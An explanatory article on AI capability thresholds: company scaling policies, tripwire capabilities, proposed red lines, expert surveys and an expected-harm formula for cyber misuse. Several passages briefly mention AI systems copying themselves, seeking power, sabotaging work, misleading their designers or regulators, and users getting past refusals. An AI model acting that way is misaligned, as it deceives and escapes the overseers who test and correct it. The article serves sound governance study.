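# Capability thresholds for AI: choosing the lines that trigger a firm response

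## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is meant to trigger a stated response. The response may be stronger security around the system, a halt in training, a legal penalty or, between states, some hostile measure. AI companies began to publish such thresholds in 2023, mostly for abilities that could help someone do mass harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into protected computer networks. Legislators have since written related thresholds into law, and some strategists want governments to set them for rival governments. Choosing where to set a threshold is difficult because stopping requires little sacrifice early in an ability's development, when the danger is still a conjecture, and far more at the most consequential abilities, when the danger is much easier to see.

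### Condition, judge and response

A developer might announce that if one of its models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release that model until specified safeguards are in place. This rule has a condition (the ability to guide the novice) and a response (no release without the safeguards). Someone must also decide whether the model has the ability, and in a company's own policy that is usually the company.

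The condition is harder to apply than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through a very similar rule in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His novice has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model meets the condition if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Each of these choices moves the line. For example, a richer or better-trained novice needs less help, so a weaker model would cross it.

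Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean letting people build the weapon. Whoever judges whether a model has crossed the threshold must infer it from safer tests, which leaves room for discretion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify a crossing. Two rules with the same condition and response can therefore produce quite different results if a government laboratory judges one and the company that hopes to sell the model judges the other.

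In response, Karnofsky asks for two safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run and alter the model. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy or even store the model. An earlier version of the rule appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests models for dangerous abilities. Under that version, a developer without protection against misuse would not deploy the model, even internally. If it lacked adequate security, it would also stop developing further models with such abilities. Crossing the threshold may therefore barely affect a company that has both safeguards ready, but force an unprepared one to stop its whole programme.

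Published policies do not always specify all three parts. Google DeepMind's first framework, for example, set conditions but left the response undecided. Karnofsky noted that it listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

### Compute, capability and risk

The trigger in the weapon rule is an ability. It could instead have been the size of the training run or the expected harm.

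| Kind of threshold | The weapon rule rewritten | When the developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Safeguards for every model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training starts |
| Capability | Safeguards for every model that can guide a novice through the work | Once there is a model to test |
| Risk | Safeguards wherever release would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than a set amount | Once someone can estimate the attackers, the defences and the harm |

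A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs during training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ of them counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties in testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The American Executive Order 14110 required reporting at 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked.

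Compute thresholds are attractive for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before building anything, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it from outside. Compute thresholds also burden few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a handful of firms can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each.

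But a fixed number becomes outdated in two ways. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American lines, in about twenty months, so a line meant for a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. Better algorithms and more computation when answering also let a developer reach the same ability with a smaller training run, which may fall below the line. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses this shift as its example of how a proxy goes wrong.

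Most of this literature concludes that compute should serve as an easy first filter. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that it should be the primary trigger, even for a pause in development, because tests cannot be relied on to find dangers that nobody has thought of yet. This objection has force, since the weapon rule catches only weapons. However, a compute threshold also catches harmless models. That matters little if the response is to notify a regulator, but compute alone seems too blunt a measure to justify halting a training run.

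Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than the risk itself. Capabilities are still a proxy, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it and how well society has prepared. For example, Karnofsky notes that tight controls on DNA synthesis and other key materials might make a weapon infeasible to produce even with expert advice. A model could then cross the threshold while adding little danger, and the developer would pay for safeguards that did little to reduce risk.

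Risk thresholds avoid that mistake because they state how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Other industries have long used them. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Such numbers also put different dangers on one scale, so that a company does not spend heavily on one risk and neglect an equal one. But Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a number has an incentive to produce a low one. When Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate expected harm from biological misuse, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. Koessler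 and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The kind of threshold a company chooses can affect whether a model crosses it. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its cybersecurity threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by additional expected harm, so the same ability could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

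### Red lines, early warnings and bans

Here, a red line means a threshold that its author says must not be crossed, with a halt or a penalty if it is, though people often use the term for any AI threshold. The weapon rule is not a red line, because the developer may build the model, and even sell it, once the safeguards exist. It would be one if it banned everyone from building such a model. Some early proposals came close to this for the gravest abilities. METR suggested that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring such a model sooner. No adequate protection existed for either case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term more broadly, for limits on impacts and types of use as well as on abilities, and note that red lines are difficult to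 agree on and enforce.

An early-warning level is set below the threshold itself. Developers need one because their tests are usually easier than the real task. A model that fails an exam on laboratory methods probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but passing the exam does not show that a model can. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response is due once tests suggest that the ability is near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. These developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the models had the ability.

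A capability threshold differs from a ban on a use or a behaviour. A developer's acceptable-use policy may forbid customers to seek help with weapons, however capable the model is, and a customer breaks it by seeking that help. A threshold takes effect when the model becomes able to help, before anyone has asked it to, which is the reason to have one where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

### Three authors of the same rule

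A developer can set a threshold for itself, a legislator can set one for developers, and a state can set one for a rival state. All three could adopt the weapon rule in almost the same words, but it would be a promise from the developer, an order from the legislator and a threat from the state.

A developer that makes the promise has full access to the model and can test it closely, but it can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, described its first policy as a framework that would "evolve over time". The main things holding such a company to its word are its internal governance and the embarrassment of a visible breach. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, explained that Anthropic's policy was a formal directive of its board, which ultimately answers to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

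A legislator writes rules for companies that may dislike them, and so needs a condition that an official can establish and a court can accept. This is part of the appeal of counting training operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws also oblige companies to mitigate risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition of catastrophe doesn't specify the level of ability at which one becomes likely. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate party to decide how much risk is acceptable, though they also advise companies to begin experimenting on their own.

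When one state sets a threshold for another, there is usually no inspector or court. The state that sets it must use intelligence to infer its rival's progress on models the rival has every reason to hide, and the rival never agreed to the wording. The threshold can then work only by deterrence, which requires the rival to expect that crossing it would bring more harm than benefit. A condition precise enough for a company's test team may be useless here, because the state that set the threshold cannot run the test.

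### Deciding in advance

The weapon rule is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a certain ability, certain measures will be in place or work will stop. One reason to tie the promise to an ability rather than a date is that nobody knows when a model will gain it. Amodei argued that AI's general improvement is predictable but the arrival of a specific skill is not, and compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power.

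The case for deciding early is that once a company has paid for a training run and sees a competitor preparing a launch, it has strong reasons to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and argue that criteria fixed beforehand can prevent it. They are discussing risk thresholds, but the point also applies to capability thresholds. The if-clause also avoids the expense of safeguards until the ability appears. Restrictions that users cannot get around and security that could withstand a foreign intelligence service are difficult and costly, and a model that cannot help the novice does not need them.

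This makes the commitment acceptable to people who disagree about the danger. Karnofsky reasons that people who expect the ability soon will also expect real safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect that little beyond testing will be required. A date or a blanket moratorium would not suit both groups in this way. The commitment also gives a company something to plan for. According to Amodei, Anthropic's security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready when the models were.

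Karnofsky acknowledges that tests can probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, and that many of today's tests and safeguards may look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also says the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. He does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Rivals are the hardest problem. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the world may end up no safer. METR and Karnofsky would both let a developer include an escape clause that permits it to continue when others are pressing ahead. METR would require the developer to exhaust other remedies first, and to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. The clause is reasonable in itself, but it returns the decision to the company when rivalry is greatest,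 and the commitment was supposed to keep rivalry from influencing that decision. Both METR and Karnofsky look to regulation to solve this problem.

### From the first company policies to Seoul

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, the first from a major AI company. It built on a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and METR set out the general idea a week later. The policy ranked models in AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect is the commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind. Amodei presented the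 policy to governments as a prototype for regulation at the British AI Safety Summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company had chosen them, and include input from its home government as appropriate. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the system. UK Government's *New commitment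 to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed, in a separate statement, to work on shared risk thresholds, including for AI that could help with biological and chemical weapons.

The Seoul text extended the if-then form from three companies to sixteen, but it settled little about the thresholds themselves. It allows a company to define them by a system's abilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the system, or other factors. It requires that someone be able to assess whether a system has breached them, but does not specify who, so the resulting policies vary. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 METR comparison of twelve policies, in which nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

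## Which capabilities are given a threshold

The Seoul commitments left each company to choose which abilities deserve a threshold, and the companies that had already chosen gave little explanation of their choices. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) tries to supply that reasoning. Karnofsky defines a tripwire as an ability dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly safeguards, which makes it effectively a capability threshold. He proposes five criteria for choosing tripwires and six candidates, and warns that further analysis may undermine the case for any of them. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

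### Five criteria and six candidates

An ability qualifies for a threshold only if it has a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a widely deployed model with that ability would add to the dangers society already faces. The safeguards against it must also be hard to build, because a developer can put simple protections in place as soon as a risk looks plausible, without an elaborate promise to do so. Hard safeguards include refusals that determined users cannot get around, security that would stop thieves with inside help from taking the model's weights, and good evidence that the model is not seeking power for itself.

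The third criterion is the size of the damage. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He does not quantify "nontrivial" or "substantial", but if they meant 1 percent and 10 percent, for instance, both thresholds would equal an expected loss of $1 billion. The figures are based on the rule that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits lost by delaying a model. The risk must also remain this high after accounting for how society would respond. An AI system that is very useful for fraud might not meet this criterion, because early cases would lead banks to invest in better detection before losses grew too large.

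Fourth, the wording must be precise enough to guide a test. Karnofsky wants each tripwire paired with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passes it, the developer has no practical way left to rule out the ability and should arguably act as if the model may well have it. The limit eval also helps developers design tests that are easier to run, since any task a model would need to complete to pass the limit eval can serve as an early screen.

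The fifth criterion is that the ability might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky mostly keeps to abilities that some human experts already have and that a remote worker could exercise through a computer. He also leaves out an ability if another tripwire would give warning of it. This keeps the list short, but if an ability he left out as too far off came early, no response would be ready.

The six candidates are models able to:

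- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, much as in the weapon rule;
- raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts as of 2023;
- raise a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them;
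- dramatically increase the number of people that professional persuaders can win over per dollar;
- do all the work of a leading AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly accelerate AI progress compared with 2022–2024.

Karnofsky drew these six from conversations with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, then roughly estimated the damage with and without safeguards. He acknowledges that no in-depth public study yet supports any of them.

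He also thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker, because the damage from broad cyber operations is hard to estimate and the yearly cost of major attacks appears to have been falling. His worst recent example, the 2017 NotPetya attack, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, which only just reaches his lower figure. He thinks annual damage could rise to tens of billions of dollars if such attacks became far more common and defenders could not keep up, though defenders might keep up by using the same models to find and repair flaws.

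Automated AI research is given a threshold because it could bring on the other dangers on the list. A leading research team has at most a few hundred people, and a model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. Progress could then speed up so much that the other dangers arrived together, before anyone had built the safeguards. Karnofsky calls the worst of these scenarios speculative and highly debatable, but he gives a second reason for the tripwire that holds even if progress doesn't speed up this way. Developers are trying hard to make models good at AI research, and experiments there give quick results, so models will probably be able to do research in AI before they can do it in fields such as robotics.

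### Biological weapons and persuasion

Expert-level help with biological weapons meets the criteria better than anything else on the list. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that could replace a human adviser would remove the knowledge barrier for everyone with access to it. The damage could be enormous, since estimates of the economic output lost to COVID-19 run to trillions of dollars. Effective safeguards are hard to build, because users have been able to get past commercial models' refusals on nearly any task.

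Researchers can test for this ability too, though only by proxy. They could ask novices to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, giving some of them the model and others only textbooks and search engines. If the group with the model did much better and succeeded reasonably often, that would be strong evidence of the ability.

Karnofsky thinks a human expert might be able to guide a novice through the work remotely, by exchanging messages, pictures and video, but this premise of his argument was untested when he wrote. If much of the work takes manual skill that can't be taught over a screen, a model that matched the expert's knowledge would add much less danger than the threshold implies. He suggests testing the premise directly, with human experts playing the part of the future AI. This experiment would be unusually useful for deciding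 where to set the threshold because it could be run well before a dangerous model exists.

Persuasion is the easiest of the six to measure. Political scientists have already estimated how well television advertisements and canvassing change votes, and their estimates can be used to calculate a cost per vote. An expert persuader could design a campaign around an AI that talks to each voter individually, try it on randomly chosen volunteers, and compare its cost per vote with that of the older methods. Karnofsky says he picked this version of the tripwire partly because it suits concrete tests so well.

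For political persuasion, it is hard to say how large the harm is and what response should follow. Karnofsky cannot quantify the harm of a manipulated election, and claims only that it is plausibly large enough to warrant a threshold. If developers forbid political persuasion, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when he wrote, the people who benefit are those willing to break the rules or steal the weights. If developers allow it, money and computing power may bring more political influence than they do now. Karnofsky accepts that in some cases the best response might be to let everyone use the model for persuasion. An if-then commitment has to specify a response, but crossing this threshold could justify either tighter or looser restrictions. He proposes that it trigger a more intensive review, which is sensible but much weaker than what he asks for in biology.

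The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that some participants at a London meeting in December 2025 wanted to go much further and bar from release any system able to shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large share of its users. They also saw that such a line would be hard to apply, because nobody has settled what counts as "material" manipulation, and psychological harm varies between people and often appears late. Several of them argued that if regulators wait for numbers, slow and widespread harms will never be addressed. This is a fair criticism of Karnofsky's criteria, which favour dangers that are sudden, expensive and easy to test, but it doesn't show that a threshold is the right tool for slower ones.

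### What the companies have chosen

The three companies with the longest-standing frameworks all have thresholds for biology, but they differ on which other capabilities get one. The Anthropic entries in the table come from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The biology entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind paraphrase wording Karnofsky quoted in 2024, but both companies updated their frameworks in 2025. The cyber entries for those two companies follow the 2026 comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

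| Ability | Company and date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, 2026 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Biology | Anthropic, 2026 (second threshold) | Significantly helps stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, to do so with weapons that could be far worse than COVID-19 |
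| Biology | OpenAI, 2024 | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |
| Biology | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means |
| Cyber | Anthropic, 2026 | No threshold |
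| Cyber | OpenAI, 2026 | Defined by what the model can do |
| Cyber | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Defined by additional expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, 2026 | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |

The biology thresholds look similar, but different capabilities would cross them. Anthropic's first threshold requires a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, while OpenAI's 2024 wording set no minimum level of damage. A model that helped a student make something capable of killing a few people might have crossed OpenAI's line but not Anthropic's. Words such as "meaningfully" and "significantly" also leave room for interpretation. Karnofsky complained that the tests attached to the 2024 texts were too easy to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so once a model passes them, the company has to decide how to interpret those words.

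Anthropic's version 3.0 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for sabotage. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. None of the four covers cyberattack. Karnofsky's doubts about the scale of cyber damage would support leaving it out, but he had another reason for a cyber tripwire, since a model with cyberattack skills could help a state steal the weights of future models. Secure weights are part of the safeguard for every other dangerous ability, so a developer that leaves out cyber may miss a threat to its biology safeguards.

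Later revisions seem to have left that gap open. Anthropic describes three updates from April and May 2026 and mentions no cyber threshold in any of them. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research, which refers to doubling the rate of progress. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. The difference is considerable, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. The wording of OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is also in dispute.

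Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", in Anthropic's words. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, the threshold had been about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The summary adds that Anthropic regards this as a clarification. If the summary is right, the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model can help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists in the world. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

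Such changes go back to the policy's second version, in October 2024, when Anthropic revised its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching the threshold would now prompt more testing rather than automatic safeguards, because the company no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for them. The same update added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. Developers have good reasons to correct thresholds they set when they knew less, but an outsider relying on a threshold should expect the level, and even the capability it covers, to change within a year or two.

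The thresholds on Anthropic's list also differ in how much they bind the company, with a firmer promise for chemical and biological risks, the danger people understand best, than for automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic will keep at least its current protections at the chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursuing the goals in a published roadmap.

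### How outsiders grade the lists

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks published after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers supplied quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

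Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These grades predate Anthropic's version 3.0. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall must have causes other than the difficulty of the subject.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks. They watch a fixed set of categories, such as weapons and cyberattack, and have no stated process for noticing dangers outside it. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a definition, a company can say that a capability is dangerous but cannot explain why it set the threshold at one level rather than another.

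The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues grade whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in a field this young. Their criteria come from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Other assessments are broader. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, uses 33 indicators across six domains and covers much that companies do outside their frameworks.

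### What experts and the public favour

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how widely people share the ideals against which frameworks are graded. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the study in August 2025. It combined an expert survey with a public consultation, both held between July and October 2024. The researchers invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and 166 took part. Each could rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The public consultation asked six open questions on a website and had 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey.

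The ratings come from the experts alone. Three analysts pooled the written answers from the experts and the public, kept those that at least two analysts found relevant to a theme, and sorted these into categories. The study therefore records the public's preferences only as counts of comments, and the 45 volunteers who logged in to discuss AI thresholds are not a representative sample of the public.

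Experts wanted several kinds of threshold used together. Average support was 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds, 1.01 for red lines (which the survey defined as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards), and only 0.28 for compute thresholds. In the consultation, capability thresholds were again the most popular alternative to compute, with 19 participants in favour. Fourteen wanted thresholds based on where a system is used and how many people it reaches, 13 wanted risk thresholds, and 11 wanted thresholds based on autonomy. Twenty-six thought compute should only complement other measures, and three thought it was enough by itself.

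Support among the experts weakened as the response became more drastic. They agreed strongly (1.21) that a capability threshold should show when a model needs more safeguards, but only mildly (0.50) that it should help determine whether to pause development. The second statement was among the most divisive in the survey. Agreement rose to 0.83 for pausing if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 for pausing if a model crossed a red line. Experts seem more willing to accept a pause if they have agreed beforehand that no safeguard would be adequate.

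Survey respondents favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models (1.05), which is also Karnofsky's first criterion. They agreed just as strongly (1.06) that the lack of consensus on threat models makes this difficult. They firmly rejected leaving the choice to companies alone (−1.43) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

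### Attempts to agree between countries

Scientists from China and the West made an early attempt at a common list in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. As Schuett and colleagues summarise the statement, it proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
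- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The last of these has no counterpart among Karnofsky's six. It protects the tests, since a model that can hide an ability makes every threshold based on that ability unreliable. The line on power concerns what a system does, so it is closer to a ban on a behaviour than to a capability threshold. The line on self-improvement is looser than Karnofsky's tripwire, because a company that automated nearly all of its research, with staff approving and assisting each step, could cross the tripwire without crossing the line. Seven months after the scientists made self-replication a red line, Anthropic decided that an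 early form of it did not require stronger safeguards.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to take over the task of choosing the lines and to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The Future Society helped launch it in September 2025, around the United Nations General Assembly.

In December 2025 the same organisation brought 76 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries to the Athens Roundtable, held that year in London, to discuss what the limits should be. They identified seven areas. Four matched or resembled items on the earlier lists: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and large-scale manipulation, which they grouped with child safety. The other three were AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice. The Future Society notes that the specific lines had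 support but not full consensus.

Many of these proposals ban particular uses of AI, such as launching a nuclear weapon or deciding a criminal sentence, rather than setting capability thresholds. A court or ministry can obey such a ban without measuring a model's abilities, but the ban offers little protection against someone who ignores it.

Participants thought some areas already had a legal foundation. For weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to extend the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI through litigation and international court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker. Several also argued for presenting the lines on autonomous weapons as interpretations of existing international humanitarian law. A limit on self-improvement seemed much harder to set. Participants observed that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other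 AI systems, so any limit would fall at a point in a continuous process that someone could call arbitrary.

The participants were not counting on the kind of agreement the Global Call wanted, because they expected governments to avoid binding international constraints while competing over AI. They broadly agreed that working through procurement rules, national laws and existing coalitions would be more practical. They still named several meetings in 2026 that could advance the red lines, including the AI summit in India in February, the G7 summit in France in June and a United Nations dialogue in July. In early October 2026, the Call's deadline was almost three months away, and the last meeting on their list, the G20 summit in Miami, was due on 14 and 15 December.

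## How the level is fixed

Once a company has chosen an ability to watch, it must decide what level of it should trigger a response. Published frameworks rarely explain this decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed in its November update that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's abilities to real-world effects.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or, ideally, a regulator first state how much risk it will tolerate. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps from an ability to the damage it might cause, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the tolerable amount. They can also use the model to choose the response, by identifying which safeguards would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety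 goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

This method considers how likely a catastrophe is. In 2024, companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause one, with less attention to its likelihood. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

Choosing a tolerable level of risk is hard, and other industries don't agree on one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The right limit also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that sets a low limit for each of many separate dangers may still accept a large total risk. The period matters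 too, since a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Koessler and colleagues do not want risk estimates alone to fix the threshold. There is little data from past incidents, so analysts must rely on modelling and expert judgement, which handle rare disasters poorly and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Because companies have a reason to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack.

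They would even let a company keep a threshold that seems too lax based on the estimates, if the ability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is reasonable while the estimates are so poor. But a company that wants a lax threshold can usually claim one of these reasons, so someone outside the company needs to check the claim.

### An expected-harm formula

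Anterola and colleagues turn this approach into arithmetic for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route that an attacker might take, they calculate:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that the AI model adds is the total harm from the routes in a world with the model, minus the total in a world without it.

In an invented example with a single route, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of 10 successes and $20 million. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts and 2 percent succeed, for a total of 60 successes and $120 million. The model therefore adds $100 million of damage a year. Harm rises sixfold because attempts triple and the success rate doubles, so two changes that look moderate separately can have a large combined effect.

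The final step adjusts the estimated harm for how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier of 1 for public access through the company's own servers. They double the harm if anyone can download the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. Filters on a public service roughly halve the harm. If the company serves only vetted customers, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. In the invented example, the added harm would be $200 million with downloadable weights and between $100,000 and $9 million with vetted customers.

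If the tolerable limit were $50 million of added harm a year, the company could offer the model to vetted customers but not to the public. Under this method, the danger of a given level of ability depends on how the model is released, so a threshold has to specify the kind of release it applies to.

### What the formula gives for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues base their scenario without AI on an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten routes, from ordinary phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. They use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the AI model. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts in a British government test.

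Phishing contributes the most. The calculation assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 percent more with it. If 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, they do $19.2 billion of damage. Public access to the model adds $67.9 billion of damage a year across all ten routes.

| Who can use the model | Added yearly harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
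|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

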